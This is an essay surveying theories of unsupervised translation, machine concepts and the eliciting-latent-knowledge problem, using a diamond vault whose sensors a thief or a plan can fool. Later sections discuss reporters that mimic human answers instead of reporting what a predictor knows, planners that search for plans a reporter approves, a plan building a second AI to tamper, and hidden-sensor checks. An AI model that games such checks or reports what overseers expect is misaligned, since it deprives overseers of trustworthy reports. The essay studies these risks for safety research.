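*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) explains why it could be possible to translate without paired examples, with sperm whales in mind. A language model assigns over a thousand times more probability to a calf nursing from its mother than from its father. Wrong translations will tend to produce unlikely sentences like the one about the father, so we can look for the translator whose output is most plausible overall.

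They give a small example in Welsh. Suppose you know these English sentences:

- sharks eat salmon
- salmon eat herring
- sharks eat sharks
- herring eat mysidacea (tiny shrimp-like animals)

You then come across three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in all three, so it probably means "eat". Only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" means "shark". The other thing sharks eat is salmon, so "eog" means "salmon", and "bennog" must mean "herring".

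Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks in both languages, the puzzle has two solutions. The two remaining Welsh sentences mean that a siarc eats an eog and an eog eats a bennog. The three nouns could equally well mean shark, salmon and herring, or salmon, herring and mysidacea. Hearing the same two sentences more often would not help to decide between these translations.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Their model has *n* English words and *r* foreign ones, with random facts about which things are related. Let *d* be the average number of facts per word, *m* the number of foreign sentences available, and α the agreement between the two languages about the facts, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the most plausible translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

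log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Collecting more sentences shrinks only the term on the right, and halving that term takes four times as many sentences. The term on the left shrinks only if the languages express more facts about each word or agree about more of them. Halving the agreement makes this term four times as large. A language that expresses more facts about each word is therefore easier to translate, because a wrong translation has more chances to produce an error.

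Their other model assumes only that some things, such as dying three times tomorrow, are nonsense in both languages. It makes no assumption about grammar. Suppose that a fifth of all possible English texts are nonsense, and that a wrong translator in effect picks English texts at random. That translator would get through 20 foreign sentences without producing nonsense about 1.2% of the time. Of 100,000 wrong translators, around 1,150 would pass that test, and after 100 sentences almost certainly none would remain. The number of sentences needed grows with the length of the description that picks out one translator from the candidates, roughly as it does when learning from paired examples.

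This works only if there are not too many candidate translations. If every one-to-one matching of foreign texts with English ones were a candidate, the bound on the error would be too large to be useful. As with the tests on neural networks, the result depends on restricting the complexity of the mapping.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the candidates include a correct translator, which they picture as a mermaid who speaks both English and whale. Quine would have denied that the mermaid's translations were the only right ones. But the theorem is still a problem for him, because where the bound is small, every candidate at least as plausible as the mermaid translates nearly all sentences as she does. Two manuals that disagreed in countless places could not both be that plausible. The theorem doesn't rule out the permutations, since they don't change which sentences are paired.

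A consistent mistake can be hard to keep up. In one passage, a speaker comes back from a reef and reports seeing turtles there. If a translator changes "reef" to "ocean basin" in only one paragraph, the passage becomes about 10,000 times less likely. If the translator changes it in both paragraphs, the passage is still about 1,000 times less likely than the original, presumably because turtles do not live at those depths. The translator would also have to change "turtles", and then whatever else depended on it. Evans had complained about the same kind of repair when he discussed white rabbits.

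The method is also a form of charity, though Goldwasser and colleagues do not call it that. It prefers translations on which the speaker says what we would expect. We would expect whales to talk about different things than people do, so they suggest telling the language model what to expect. One model rated "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times likelier than the same sentence about a squid. When the words "A sperm whale said" came first, it rated the squid sentence over 5,000 times likelier.

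In the vault case, nobody would know what to tell the model, because the report that matters is one people do not expect. It may help that a single translator has to handle every run. A simple translator that already fits thousands of ordinary thefts cannot easily contain an exception for the one that would surprise us. But Goldwasser and colleagues admit that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

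### Converting one model's vectors into another's

The clearest success in translating without paired examples is between language models. Many models represent a text as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and give texts with similar meanings similar lists. But two models' lists for the same text usually have nothing obvious in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for converting one model's embeddings into another's without using any text embedded by both.

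A simpler problem shows how this is possible. Suppose two maps show the same three towns without names. If the towns are three, four and five kilometres apart, you can match the maps in only one way. If all three distances are the same, you can match them in six ways, and you can't tell from the maps which is right. Embeddings of a million texts form a very uneven pattern, so there may be only one good way to match two sets of them.

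Jha and colleagues gave their system a million embeddings from each model, made from different passages. The system learns to turn each embedding into a shared form and then into the other model's format. Training rewards it when a separate network cannot tell the converted embeddings from real ones, when converting there and back returns the original, and when texts that were close together stay close together. To test it, the researchers converted the embedding of a new text and checked whether the nearest of the other model's embeddings belonged to the same text. These are the results for pairs of models with different underlying architectures:

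| Test texts | Choices | Nearest embedding was the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| Passages like those in training, to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

Without conversion, the nearest embedding was almost never the right one for such pairs of models. More data improved accuracy up to a point. For one pair, accuracy was 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million.

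The training is unreliable, though. Between unrelated models, only 3 of 15 attempts reached 80% accuracy in a fixed amount of training, compared with 14 of 15 between related models. The main results come from the best of several attempts. Jha and colleagues could recognise the good attempts by checking them against paired texts, but someone who had no pairs would need another way to recognise them.

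Jha and colleagues see their success as evidence for a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. Such convergence would greatly help translation, but some of the evidence for it has weakened. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures of similarity give larger models higher scores whether or not their representations are more alike. After they corrected for similarity due to chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

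*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures that kept their trend differ from the others in what they compare as well as in scale, so it is not yet clear what the contrast between them means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without an account of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another, the hypothesis may count accidental correlations as shared representations. The conversion results do not depend on these scores, since they count correct matches, but they come mostly from models that learned from human writing.

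### Agreement about the world or agreement about people?

If two models trained on human text have matching concepts, both may have learned them from the structure of the world, or both may have copied them from the people who wrote the text. The experiments do not separate these explanations well. Levy and colleagues' networks learned no English, but they started with a shared vision system that had already been trained on pictures that people had sorted into categories. Accuracy dropped with CLIP, which suggests that matching gets harder as training differs more, although CLIP had also learned from captions.

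In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues use Quine's "gavagai" to argue that an AI system's fluent English is not enough to show that it means what we mean. Two people can assume that they share the concept of an apple because they have similar senses and similar experiences with apples. That assumption is less safe with a machine. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. Wolves and snow did go together in its data, so the classifier had found real structure, but not the structure that people had in mind.

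Natural latents give a reason to expect some agreement even with a machine whose data included nothing made by people. Whether a door is open affects the light in the room, the draught, the noise from the corridor and where people walk. A predictor that captured how these vary together would have to keep track of the door in some form. The same goes for a diamond that visitors look at from every side of its glass case.

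It does not go for a diamond that a clever thief has taken. Suppose that two cameras film the case, and the thief feeds both of them the same recording. You can recover what the recording shows from either camera, but you can recover the diamond's absence from neither. Over those two parts of the world, the natural latent is the picture and not the diamond. Other parts, such as a scale under the case, might still carry the information, but people who have been fooled would expect a normal reading from the scale and the predictor would not, so they no longer agree on the observations as the theorem requires. A thief who removes the evidence is removing the redundancy on which the guarantee depends. (The application to the door and the vault is an inference from the theorem.)

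## What if the machine has concepts that we lack?

If a machine sorts things in a way that no human language does, someone who questions it may have no translation available, whereas Quine's linguist has too many. Suppose a predictor distinguishes two conditions of a diamond that people have never told apart. A direct translator could find whatever in the predictor corresponds to our word "diamond", but English would still have no sentence for reporting which condition the diamond is in.

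### Davidson on languages that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson argued against the idea that different cultures, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, think so differently that one group's thoughts have no counterparts in the other's. He identified a way of thinking with a language, or with a set of languages that translate into each other. Two groups then think in radically different ways only if translation between their languages fails. The failure is total if no significant range of sentences can be translated, and partial if only some can.

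One quick argument against total failure of translation is that any evidence that we could never translate some noises is also evidence that they aren't speech. Davidson agreed with the conclusion but thought this argument came close to making it true by definition, so he looked for another test of whether something is a language.

Davidson considered two accounts of what a language does, and argued that neither lets us make sense of a language that we can't translate at all. On the first account, a language organises the world. But you organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and if foreigners arrange the same things that we talk about, we can translate much of what they say. On the second, a language fits experience. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence, past and future, is simply a true theory, so the foreign language would have to be "largely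 true but not translatable". He thought we can't make sense of this, because our best account of truth is Tarski's, which relies on translation.

Davidson also considered a chain of languages in which Saturnian translates into English and Plutonian into Saturnian, but the differences add up, so that Plutonian does not translate into English. He asked how we would know that a Saturnian speaker was translating anything. The speaker might tell us so, but we would then have to wonder whether we had understood them. Davidson was not discussing machines, but the same doubt arises if one AI system explains another to us.

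The step about truth is less convincing for a predictor than for a speaker. We don't need to translate a predictor's internal states to check how often its forecasts of the video come true, and a long run of success is good evidence that those states carry information about the world. We would still need that information even if Davidson refused to call the states true beliefs.

People who question machines need to worry about partial failures of translation, not total failure. The vault predictor forecasts video of a room we know well, and much of what it represents about doors and thieves probably has an English equivalent. Davidson accepted that one language can have a word with no matching word or phrase in another, and he thought we can recognise such a gap because so much around it translates. One such gap is enough to cause trouble if it hides what happened to the diamond.

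### Contents that no human sentence has

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that AI systems could have gaps like this. Suppose that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather reports, court rulings, social media posts and traffic data. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some places where it is present: certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may turn out to be a known disease, or a new one that only needs a name. But it may also cut across our categories so badly that we can't tell what sort of thing to look for.

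In this example, we at least know that the system is classifying things, and we might learn its category from enough examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a map-making system free to redesign its own methods. It might mix spatial, temporal and political relations in one diagram until nobody could recognise the result as a map.

A follower of Quine and Davidson could object that their method always produces some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. We might see that a system sorts objects intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorts them in the same way. And the method may have nothing to work on, since it requires a subject with beliefs and desires, while present AI systems seem to have no desires and only rough analogues of beliefs. (Most of Lewis's constraints had nothing to apply to in a predictor for much the same reason.)

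Like Rane and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever warn against relying on fluent English. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", they think it takes a controversial argument to show that the output means Lucie is high risk. Davidson made a similar point about people. He imagined a minister who orders everyone to talk about states of the body instead of emotions. People might obey but use the new words for the old ideas.

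Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that a machine's states could get their content from different kinds of facts than our words do. For example, the meaning of our words may depend on what speakers intend, while a network may have nothing like intentions. An interpreter who relied on human principles could then misread even the states that seemed familiar. Their argument, much of which they describe as exploratory, shows that alien contents are possible but not that any existing system has them.

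Where translation fails, they suggest two substitutes. One is to find a thought of ours that corresponds closely enough to the machine's to be useful. A description of a painting leaves a lot out but still conveys some of what it shows. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", because it reports the pain while "ouch" only expresses it, but anyone who hears one in place of the other will know roughly how to react.

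The other substitute is to borrow the machine's concept by inventing a word for it. Cappelen and Dever use the word "gloobish" for whatever a system detects when its red light flashes. If "gloobish" is short for "has the feature that makes the red light flash", different things become gloobish when an engineer rewires the light. If we instead used the light only once, to pick out a property, the same things stay gloobish after the rewiring, but the light is no longer a reliable guide to them. Either way, we can use the word before we understand it. A doctor who knows only that the light is flashing can report that a patient is gloobish, but can't work out what to do about it.

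### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for machine concepts and then learn what they mean. Their best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) presents a way to extract new chess concepts from its internal representations. Hewitt and colleagues report that researchers taught such concepts to four grandmasters, who had all won world titles.

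This is encouraging, but chess is a favourable case. The grandmasters already knew nearly all the surrounding concepts, and anyone can test a chess idea by playing it out. Hewitt and colleagues say that a new concept must lie just beyond what the learner already understands, so the choice of grandmasters mattered. Most people who questioned the vault predictor would not be experts in every science it draws on.

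Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may be describable in existing words if the description is long enough. They compare this to having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. If they are right, machine concepts are not strictly untranslatable, but that may not help much, because nobody can use a book-length description to decide in one afternoon whether to approve a plan.

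Another reason for new words is that with old ones we are more likely to see human concepts where there are none. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activation indicated fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that what the unit detects probably differs from sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

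They also doubt that larger models will close the gap. Models may have come closer to our concepts while catching up with us, but a model that surpasses us must be doing something we don't know how to do. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something like this inside a chess network of grandmaster strength. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. They call the deeper representations alien, but a network about to choose a move may also just discard information it no longer needs, or store it in a form the test can't read.

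### Jade and moonshine

A missing concept can do harm even when the reporter answers our question correctly. The forum writer who warned about scrambled dictionaries imagines a vault in 1763 that contains a lump of jade. A century later, people discovered that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and its owners need jadeite specifically, although they don't know it. The predictor distinguishes the two minerals and predicts that a plan will turn the lump into nephrite. The owners ask whether the jade will still be in the vault, and a direct translator answers yes. The answer is true in their language and faithful to the predictor, but if they approve the plan, they will lose the jadeite they need.

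A reporter that improves the owners' language for them risks misleading them, as the same writer's other example shows. Suppose that people use "water" for both water and moonshine, a clear home-made spirit. They lock up a bottle of moonshine, and a robber replaces it with a bottle of H₂O. A reporter that had refined "water" to mean only H₂O would now say that there is a bottle of water in the vault, which would reassure the owners. Before the robbery, when their own bottle was there, it would have denied this. Both reports are true in the reporter's refined language, which looks the same as the owners' language but uses "water" differently.

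The writer therefore proposes a reporter that keeps to our present language and warns us when an answer leaves out something we have no words for. It would work like this:

1. List the ways in which people might refine their concepts, perhaps with a probability for each.
2. For each possible answer, work out whether it would be true under each refinement, given what the predictor takes to be so.
3. Measure how much the results vary.
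4. If they vary little, average them and give the answer that scores best. If they vary a lot, give the answer that is best in our present language, and add a warning.

Suppose the owners might go on using "jade" for both minerals (50% likely), restrict it to jadeite (40%) or restrict it to nephrite (10%). These figures are invented. The table shows whether the answer "Yes, the jade is there" is true in each case:

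| What happens to the lump | "Jade" means both | "Jade" means jadeite | "Jade" means nephrite | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | True | False | 0.09 |
| A thief takes it | False | False | False | 0 |
| It turns into nephrite | True | False | True | 0.24 |

The variance is the probability that the answer is true multiplied by the probability that it is false, so in the bottom row it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the reporter warns whenever the variance is above 0.15, it warns the owners only about the change into nephrite.

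But people did in fact go on using "jade" for both minerals. A reporter that foresaw this would give the first refinement a probability of 100%, find no variance and issue no warning, and the owners would lose their jadeite anyway. To be useful, the procedure must consider which differences matter to us as well as how our words are likely to develop. (This objection is an inference from the example, though the writer does say that it will be tricky to decide which details are relevant.)

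The writer worries that warnings will become more common as predictors surpass us. If people approve plans despite the warnings, they have stopped overseeing the machine. If they reject every plan with a warning, the machine can do little that human experts couldn't do without it.

### Could an automatic method extend our concepts?

In February 2022 three AI safety researchers argued that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts from a limited set of examples. They considered methods that take a predictor and a set of easy cases, which people can label correctly, and produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

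- **Safety.** The reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- **Generalisation.** The reporter correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

A method that met these modest-sounding requirements could apparently be repeated to reach every case beyond our knowledge. Since the reporter's yes answers are always right, you can add the new ones to the labelled examples, train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and look for another reporter. If every round adds a case until none are left, the reporters together will answer every case correctly.

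The researchers found this implausible because extending a concept often involves a choice. One of them had been at a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the right licence. The organisers could have classified this pilot in several reasonable ways, and they chose one based on why they needed the distinction. A method would need information about our purposes either to extend our concepts correctly in every case or to determine where to stop extending them, but its training examples contain only answers to factual questions.

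In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers gave a clearer example. Suppose that robotic surgery turns a pet dog into its mirror image. All its organs look healthy, but it will starve, because its molecules are now mirrored too and no food on Earth can nourish it. If you asked only whether the dog was healthy, you would not want the reporter to answer yes. Yet mirroring would not harm a diamond, and moving or turning the dog would not harm it. A reporter seems to need information about what we want from dogs and diamonds in order to identify which changes matter.

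One of several objections from readers was that the method could keep making progress forever without covering everything. For example, a reporter might be able to tell whether an essay is about astrology if the essay is short enough. You can improve it by telling it to delete a blank space at the end of a longer text and try again. Each round then adds texts with one more trailing space, but no round adds a long essay without trailing spaces. The researchers had already acknowledged that they had not proved their process would reach every case.

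Another objection was that no real reporter is perfectly safe. If each round has a 99.9% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is only about 37%. The researchers suggested training several reporters and keeping only the answers they all agree on, but this won't help much if the reporters all make the same mistakes.

Some readers also objected that repetition can't create information, since every new label comes from the old ones. The researchers replied that the first examples might already contain enough information, and that repetition might only draw out what follows from it.

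The most damaging objection was that the argument changes its subject. It begins with questions that have a definite answer in every case considered, and ends with cases where the answer depends on how we choose to adjust a concept. A method that has to handle only the definite cases does not need information about our purposes. It could label the other cases ambiguous, and people could restrict themselves to plans that leave the diamond unmistakably safe.

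This seems right about many questions, including whether a thief has taken the diamond. It is less reassuring about the dog, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have thought the question perfectly clear, as the owners of the jade did. The researchers never found a formal proof of impossibility, and such a proof would not have ruled out interpretability in general, because people could still study a network piece by piece and learn its concepts for themselves.

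### Deriving our physics from the machine's

A May 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong would not need labelled examples. Physicists can show that general relativity gives almost the same results as Newton's theory when gravity is weak and everything moves slowly. Philosophers call this reducing one theory to another, and it shows which quantities in the two theories correspond. The proposal applies the same method to a predictor, assuming unlimited computing power. You would write down the human model of physics, then search for a proof that the predictor's model reduces to it under normal conditions. The proof would show what in the predictor corresponds to a solid object, and eventually to a diamond. Because the method uses no teacher's answers, it would not reward the reporter for copying human mistakes.

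The proposal lists several difficulties. A predictor may mix detailed variables with crude ones, use several models of physics at once, or rely on rules of thumb instead of laws. Nobody has a complete definition of reduction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes a less demanding approach in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022). It starts from correlations in a model's output and looks for the reason behind them. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. If two sensors on the grid often go off one after the other, the reason may be that gliders pass both. ARC expects the same idea to apply to finding strawberries in a model of quantum physics.

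The May 2026 proposal also argues that there should be only one best mapping, because if several were equally good, human physics would not be grounded in anything. Quine would have disagreed. He accepted our physics as true but denied that anything singles out one translation of it.

The word "mass" supports him to some extent. In relativity, two quantities could correspond to Newton's mass: rest mass, which is the same at every speed, and relativistic mass, which increases as an object speeds up. For a one-kilogram object moving at 30 metres per second, they differ by about five parts in a million billion. At 90% of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is about 2.3 kilograms. Both quantities match Newton's under normal conditions, so the reduction does not determine which one his "mass" corresponds to, and in 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that nothing else does either. Whether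 the fast object has a mass of more than two kilograms therefore depends on which quantity we map "mass" to.

That need not matter for a diamond in a vault, where the two mappings agree for all practical purposes. It also suggests a way to produce the warnings described earlier. A reporter could consider every mapping on which the predictor's theory reduces to ours, and warn us when they give different answers. (No source combines the two proposals in this way.)

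The jade would still be a problem even with a reduction. The reduction would show that both jadeite and nephrite correspond to the owners' word "jade", so the reporter could identify the difference that their language leaves out. But their language also leaves out a great many other differences. For example, the arrangement of atoms in the lump changes slightly from one second to the next, and the owners use the same word throughout. The reporter would have to pick out the change from jadeite to nephrite as worth mentioning, and the reduction provides no basis for doing so.

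## Which questions about a machine's knowledge have one right answer?

The owners of the jade asked a question that had a true answer. Other questions to a machine may have no answer, or more than one. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard drew up a test for this kind of trouble in the early twentieth century. On his definition, a problem is well posed if it meets three conditions:

1. **Existence.** The problem has a solution.
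2. **Uniqueness.** It has only one.
3. **Stability.** The solution does not jump when the data change slightly.

"Find a number that is one more than itself" fails the test of existence, and "Find two numbers that add up to 2" fails uniqueness. Failures of stability are easier to miss. If x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2, then x is 2 and y is 0. But if the second sum is 2.001 instead of 2, x and y are both 1. Someone who measured that sum with an error of only 0.05% could get a very different solution.

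When Hadamard's conditions are applied to questioning a predictor, the data are its internal states and the rules for translating them, and the solution is the answer to one question. This application is an inference, because no source applies the conditions to eliciting knowledge. They have to be checked separately for each question, because a predictor's internal states could determine an answer about the camera but not about the diamond.

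### Questions that the predictor never answered

*Is ELK enough?* describes how a question about a machine's knowledge could have no right answer. Suppose that a plan feeds every sensor in the vault a simulation of an undisturbed vault, and never stops. The real diamond would then no longer affect the video, so an efficient predictor might stop tracking it and use the same part of the network to track the simulated diamond. Even a direct translator would then answer yes to "Is the diamond in the vault?", whether or not a thief had taken it. The real diamond would still be somewhere, but the predictor would no longer represent where.

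You could ask instead whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, since the predictor must have computed that before it could ignore the real diamond. But the predictor might not contain an answer to that question either if the plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor. You can predict that you will lose to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen without predicting any of his moves, and the predictor might similarly predict a normal video without computing how the second AI will produce it. You would then have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper. A reader pointed out that the system that chose the plan would probably contain more information, so the reporter should read that system as well. The writer agreed that the examples would not apply to such a reporter.

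Christiano and colleagues would probably not count these cases as failures of the reporter. One of their informal signs that a model knows something is that a feature of its computation reliably tracks that thing and improves the model's predictions. This sign is absent once the simulation starts, because nothing in the predictor then tracks the real diamond.

In a stranger example, Wentworth (2022), in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, supposes that the thief has a copy of the whole system and runs the reporter. The thief takes the diamond if the reporter predicts it will be safe and leaves it otherwise, so the reporter can't give a correct answer, however good it is.

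### When acceptable translations agree

A translation is acceptable if it meets every constraint that people agreed on in advance, such as matching the answers they are sure of, staying consistent and working on new cases. An answer is determinate if every acceptable translation gives it. David Lewis considered similarly crediting Karl, his imagined subject of interpretation, with only the beliefs that all the best interpretations assign to him.

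Which answers are determinate depends on the constraints. If the only constraint is to match people's answers in training, the direct translator and the human simulator can both be acceptable. They disagree when a thief takes the diamond but the recording looks perfect, so even "Is the diamond there?" has no determinate answer in that case. This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, because better constraints could settle the answer. But added constraints can also conflict, and then no translation meets them all.

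Scrambling what words refer to, as in the permutation argument, leaves every sentence's truth value unchanged, so it does no harm to a reporter that only answers yes-or-no questions. Translations are a problem when they turn the same internal state into sentences with opposite truth values.

Christiano and colleagues mention a borderline case of robbery in which someone replaces a diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Suppose the predictor predicts that a plan will do this to the owners' diamond over ten years, while the camera works normally. Under Translation A, a stone is still the same diamond as long as it keeps at least half of its original atoms. Under Translation B, it is the same diamond as long as it changes gradually and keeps its shape. The two translations agree about every ordinary theft, because ordinary thieves take all the atoms at once.

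| Question about the end of the ten years | Translation A | Translation B | Determinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a diamond on the pedestal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has anyone tampered with the camera? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it the diamond that the owners put there? | No | Yes | No |
| Has the plan cost the owners their diamond? | Yes | No | No |

Even if the predictor tracked every atom, A and B would still disagree, because they differ only in what they count as the same diamond.

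Translation A also has a stability problem. A one-carat diamond contains about ten thousand billion billion atoms, and halfway through the plan, replacing one of them changes A's answer from yes to no. But a sharp change does not always indicate a problem. When a thief carries the diamond through the vault door, the answer to whether it is in the vault changes within a second, yet the question is clear before and after. So a question can be well posed on all but a few runs.

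You can often replace a question that has no single right answer with one that does. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a chair. If someone replaces your chair between 7:05 and 7:06, even one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it is the same chair. But it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. You could also ask whether anything has happened to the diamond, and both translations would agree that something has.

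### One belief, two truth values

*Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* (Darmstadter, 1974) raises a problem for the idea that a reporter could use either of two acceptable translation manuals and be right. The argument is abstract, but it can be illustrated with a diamond. Suppose a speaker accepts a foreign sentence that one correct manual translates as "They still have their diamond" and another as "They have lost their diamond". A correct translation expresses the speaker's belief, so the speaker's belief is that they still have the diamond, and it is also that they have lost it. That makes them the same belief, yet one is true and the other is false.

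Quine concluded that it makes no sense to ask which of the two the speaker really believes. Darmstadter thought that the question would make sense once enough people spoke both languages. We often predict what others will do by imagining what we would do if we accepted the same sentences. Suppose that two bilingual guards have learned different manuals. One accepts the foreign sentence, takes it to mean that the diamond is gone, and calls the police. The other hears him accept it, takes it to mean that the diamond is safe, and expects an ordinary evening. Mistakes like this would push bilinguals towards a single manual, and anyone who then used a different one would keep making bad predictions.

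Darmstadter admitted that his arguments made this only somewhat probable. He also accepted that before the bilinguals agree, neither translation is the real one, and that they could settle on either. This sounds more like choosing which side of the road to drive on than like discovering a fact. But once everyone drives on the left, driving on the right is a mistake. If the owners, their lawyers and their insurers all use "the same diamond" in B's way, a reporter that uses A will mislead them, even if the predictor's internal states fit both equally well. Where people have never settled how to use a phrase, the reporter's designers may be settling it for them. (Applying Darmstadter's argument to reporters is an inference.)

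### What would make a report correct?

Christiano and colleagues say a reporter would ideally connect the predictor's model to reality, and reality to the human model. They admit they can't say precisely what these connections are, or even why they should exist.

Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, starts from a radical interpreter who knows all the physical facts and so could compare a subject's beliefs with reality directly. But to describe such an interpreter, we would have to say what form the physical facts take, and our account of meaning would then depend on a guess about what the world is made of. Demski instead imagines an ordinary person, Alice, who can judge Bob's beliefs only by comparing them with her own. To make the comparison, they need a shared way of describing things. If they sit facing each other, an object on Alice's left is on Bob's right, but both can say that it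 is to the east.

Demski proposes building a shared model of the world that includes the predictor. This model assigns probabilities to events that people understand, such as a theft, and to every step of the predictor's computation. To translate a run, you record the computation and use the shared model to calculate how probable each event is, given that record. The answer to a question X is the probability P(X | computation).

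As an invented example, suppose the probability of a theft under the shared model is 2% before anyone looks inside the predictor. A certain pattern of activations appears in 90% of cases with a theft and 1% of cases without one. If the pattern appears, the probability of a theft rises to 0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 65%.

This definition makes the answer unique, because a given shared model has only one probability for each question it covers. The predictor doesn't need a part that corresponds neatly to the word "diamond". Unlike a human simulator, the method uses everything that happens inside the predictor.

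The 90% and the 1% are hard to obtain, because the shared model has to specify how thefts relate to patterns of activation in every way the world might turn out to be, including ways nobody has thought of. Demski acknowledges that "we already have to solve an ontology translation problem", which means matching the predictor's concepts with ours, before we can use such a model to translate.

A second version of the proposal uses the human model as the shared one and assumes a person could reason with it perfectly. Demski calls this a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and work out what it knows. But there is a good argument for treating it as a standard. If some other reporter were better, either unlimited thought could show this, in which case the perfect reasoner would already be using its answers, or it could not, and we could never have a good reason to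 trust that reporter.

The argument leaves nearly all the work to the perfect reasoner, who may also do too much of it. Someone who reasoned perfectly from a record of the computation could discover consequences of a plan that the predictor never worked out, and the answer would then no longer tell us what the predictor takes to be so. Demski says it is unclear how to allow exactly the right amount of reasoning. Two people who start with different probabilities could also get different answers from the same record, so the answer is unique only once we have chosen the person. (This last objection is an inference from the definition.)

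### Narrow and ambitious aims

Christiano and colleagues make the problem easier by limiting the questions. Their narrow aim covers only questions that people already understand, and only cases where the answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what was going on. They use several examples to show where the limits lie:

- A machine builds a strawberry out of atoms. It may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry, but it is clearly false that it grew on a strawberry plant.
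- People who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, ask whether miasma made ten guests at a party ill. If the guests had flu, the reporter should say yes, because something real lies behind the cases that these people blame on miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say no.
- Tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. The reporter may call this chance, because people have no better explanation for random choices anyway. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he learned it at school.

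They think the narrow aim might be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hardest questions about the future until later. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so we can reject a plan that leads there without deciding whether they are.

A more ambitious aim would include telling us when something has influenced our decisions in ways we would not approve of. Suppose a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advert for you, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You might look back over those years and find nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could detect the advert's influence. They suggest comparing futures in which you watched different adverts that all seemed equally harmless. If you care about paperclips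 in only one of those futures, you should not trust your opinion in that future.

In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, Wei Dai asked whether the method would also filter out a friend's good arguments. The reply was that it would filter out anything that greatly changed your values, unless you specifically wanted that change. The method does not try to distinguish helping you from manipulating you, and the reply added that you might not be able to define the difference yourself.

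Another reader, Charlie Steiner, worried about questions that look clear now. Whether something is the same diamond depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and a system that searches through many plans may find cases where the details of that thinking matter. For example, if the owners approve any plan that passes translation A, and the old atoms are worth something, a planner can gain by taking just under half of them. The Alignment Research Center admitted that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but replied that it did not need one yet because the failures it had found so far were not borderline cases. That is a good reason to reject the reporters that fail, but it gives little evidence about whether a reporter that passed would stay reliable once a planner started searching for plans that the reporter approves.

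### Checking only the sensors

Wentworth's proposal is even less ambitious. He thinks training an honest reporter is as hard as training an honest question-answerer of any kind, so he leaves out the reporter and asks only whether the predictor predicts that a plan will interfere with the sensors.

To find out whether a plan would fool the sensors, you hide some of them from the planner. The predictor forecasts the readings of all the sensors, but the planner chooses a plan using only the forecasts for those that aren't hidden. The planner gains nothing by fooling the hidden sensors, and doing so might use up resources. If the two sets of forecasts conflict, you reject the plan. You don't need to translate the predictor's internal states, because you are comparing one forecast reading with another.

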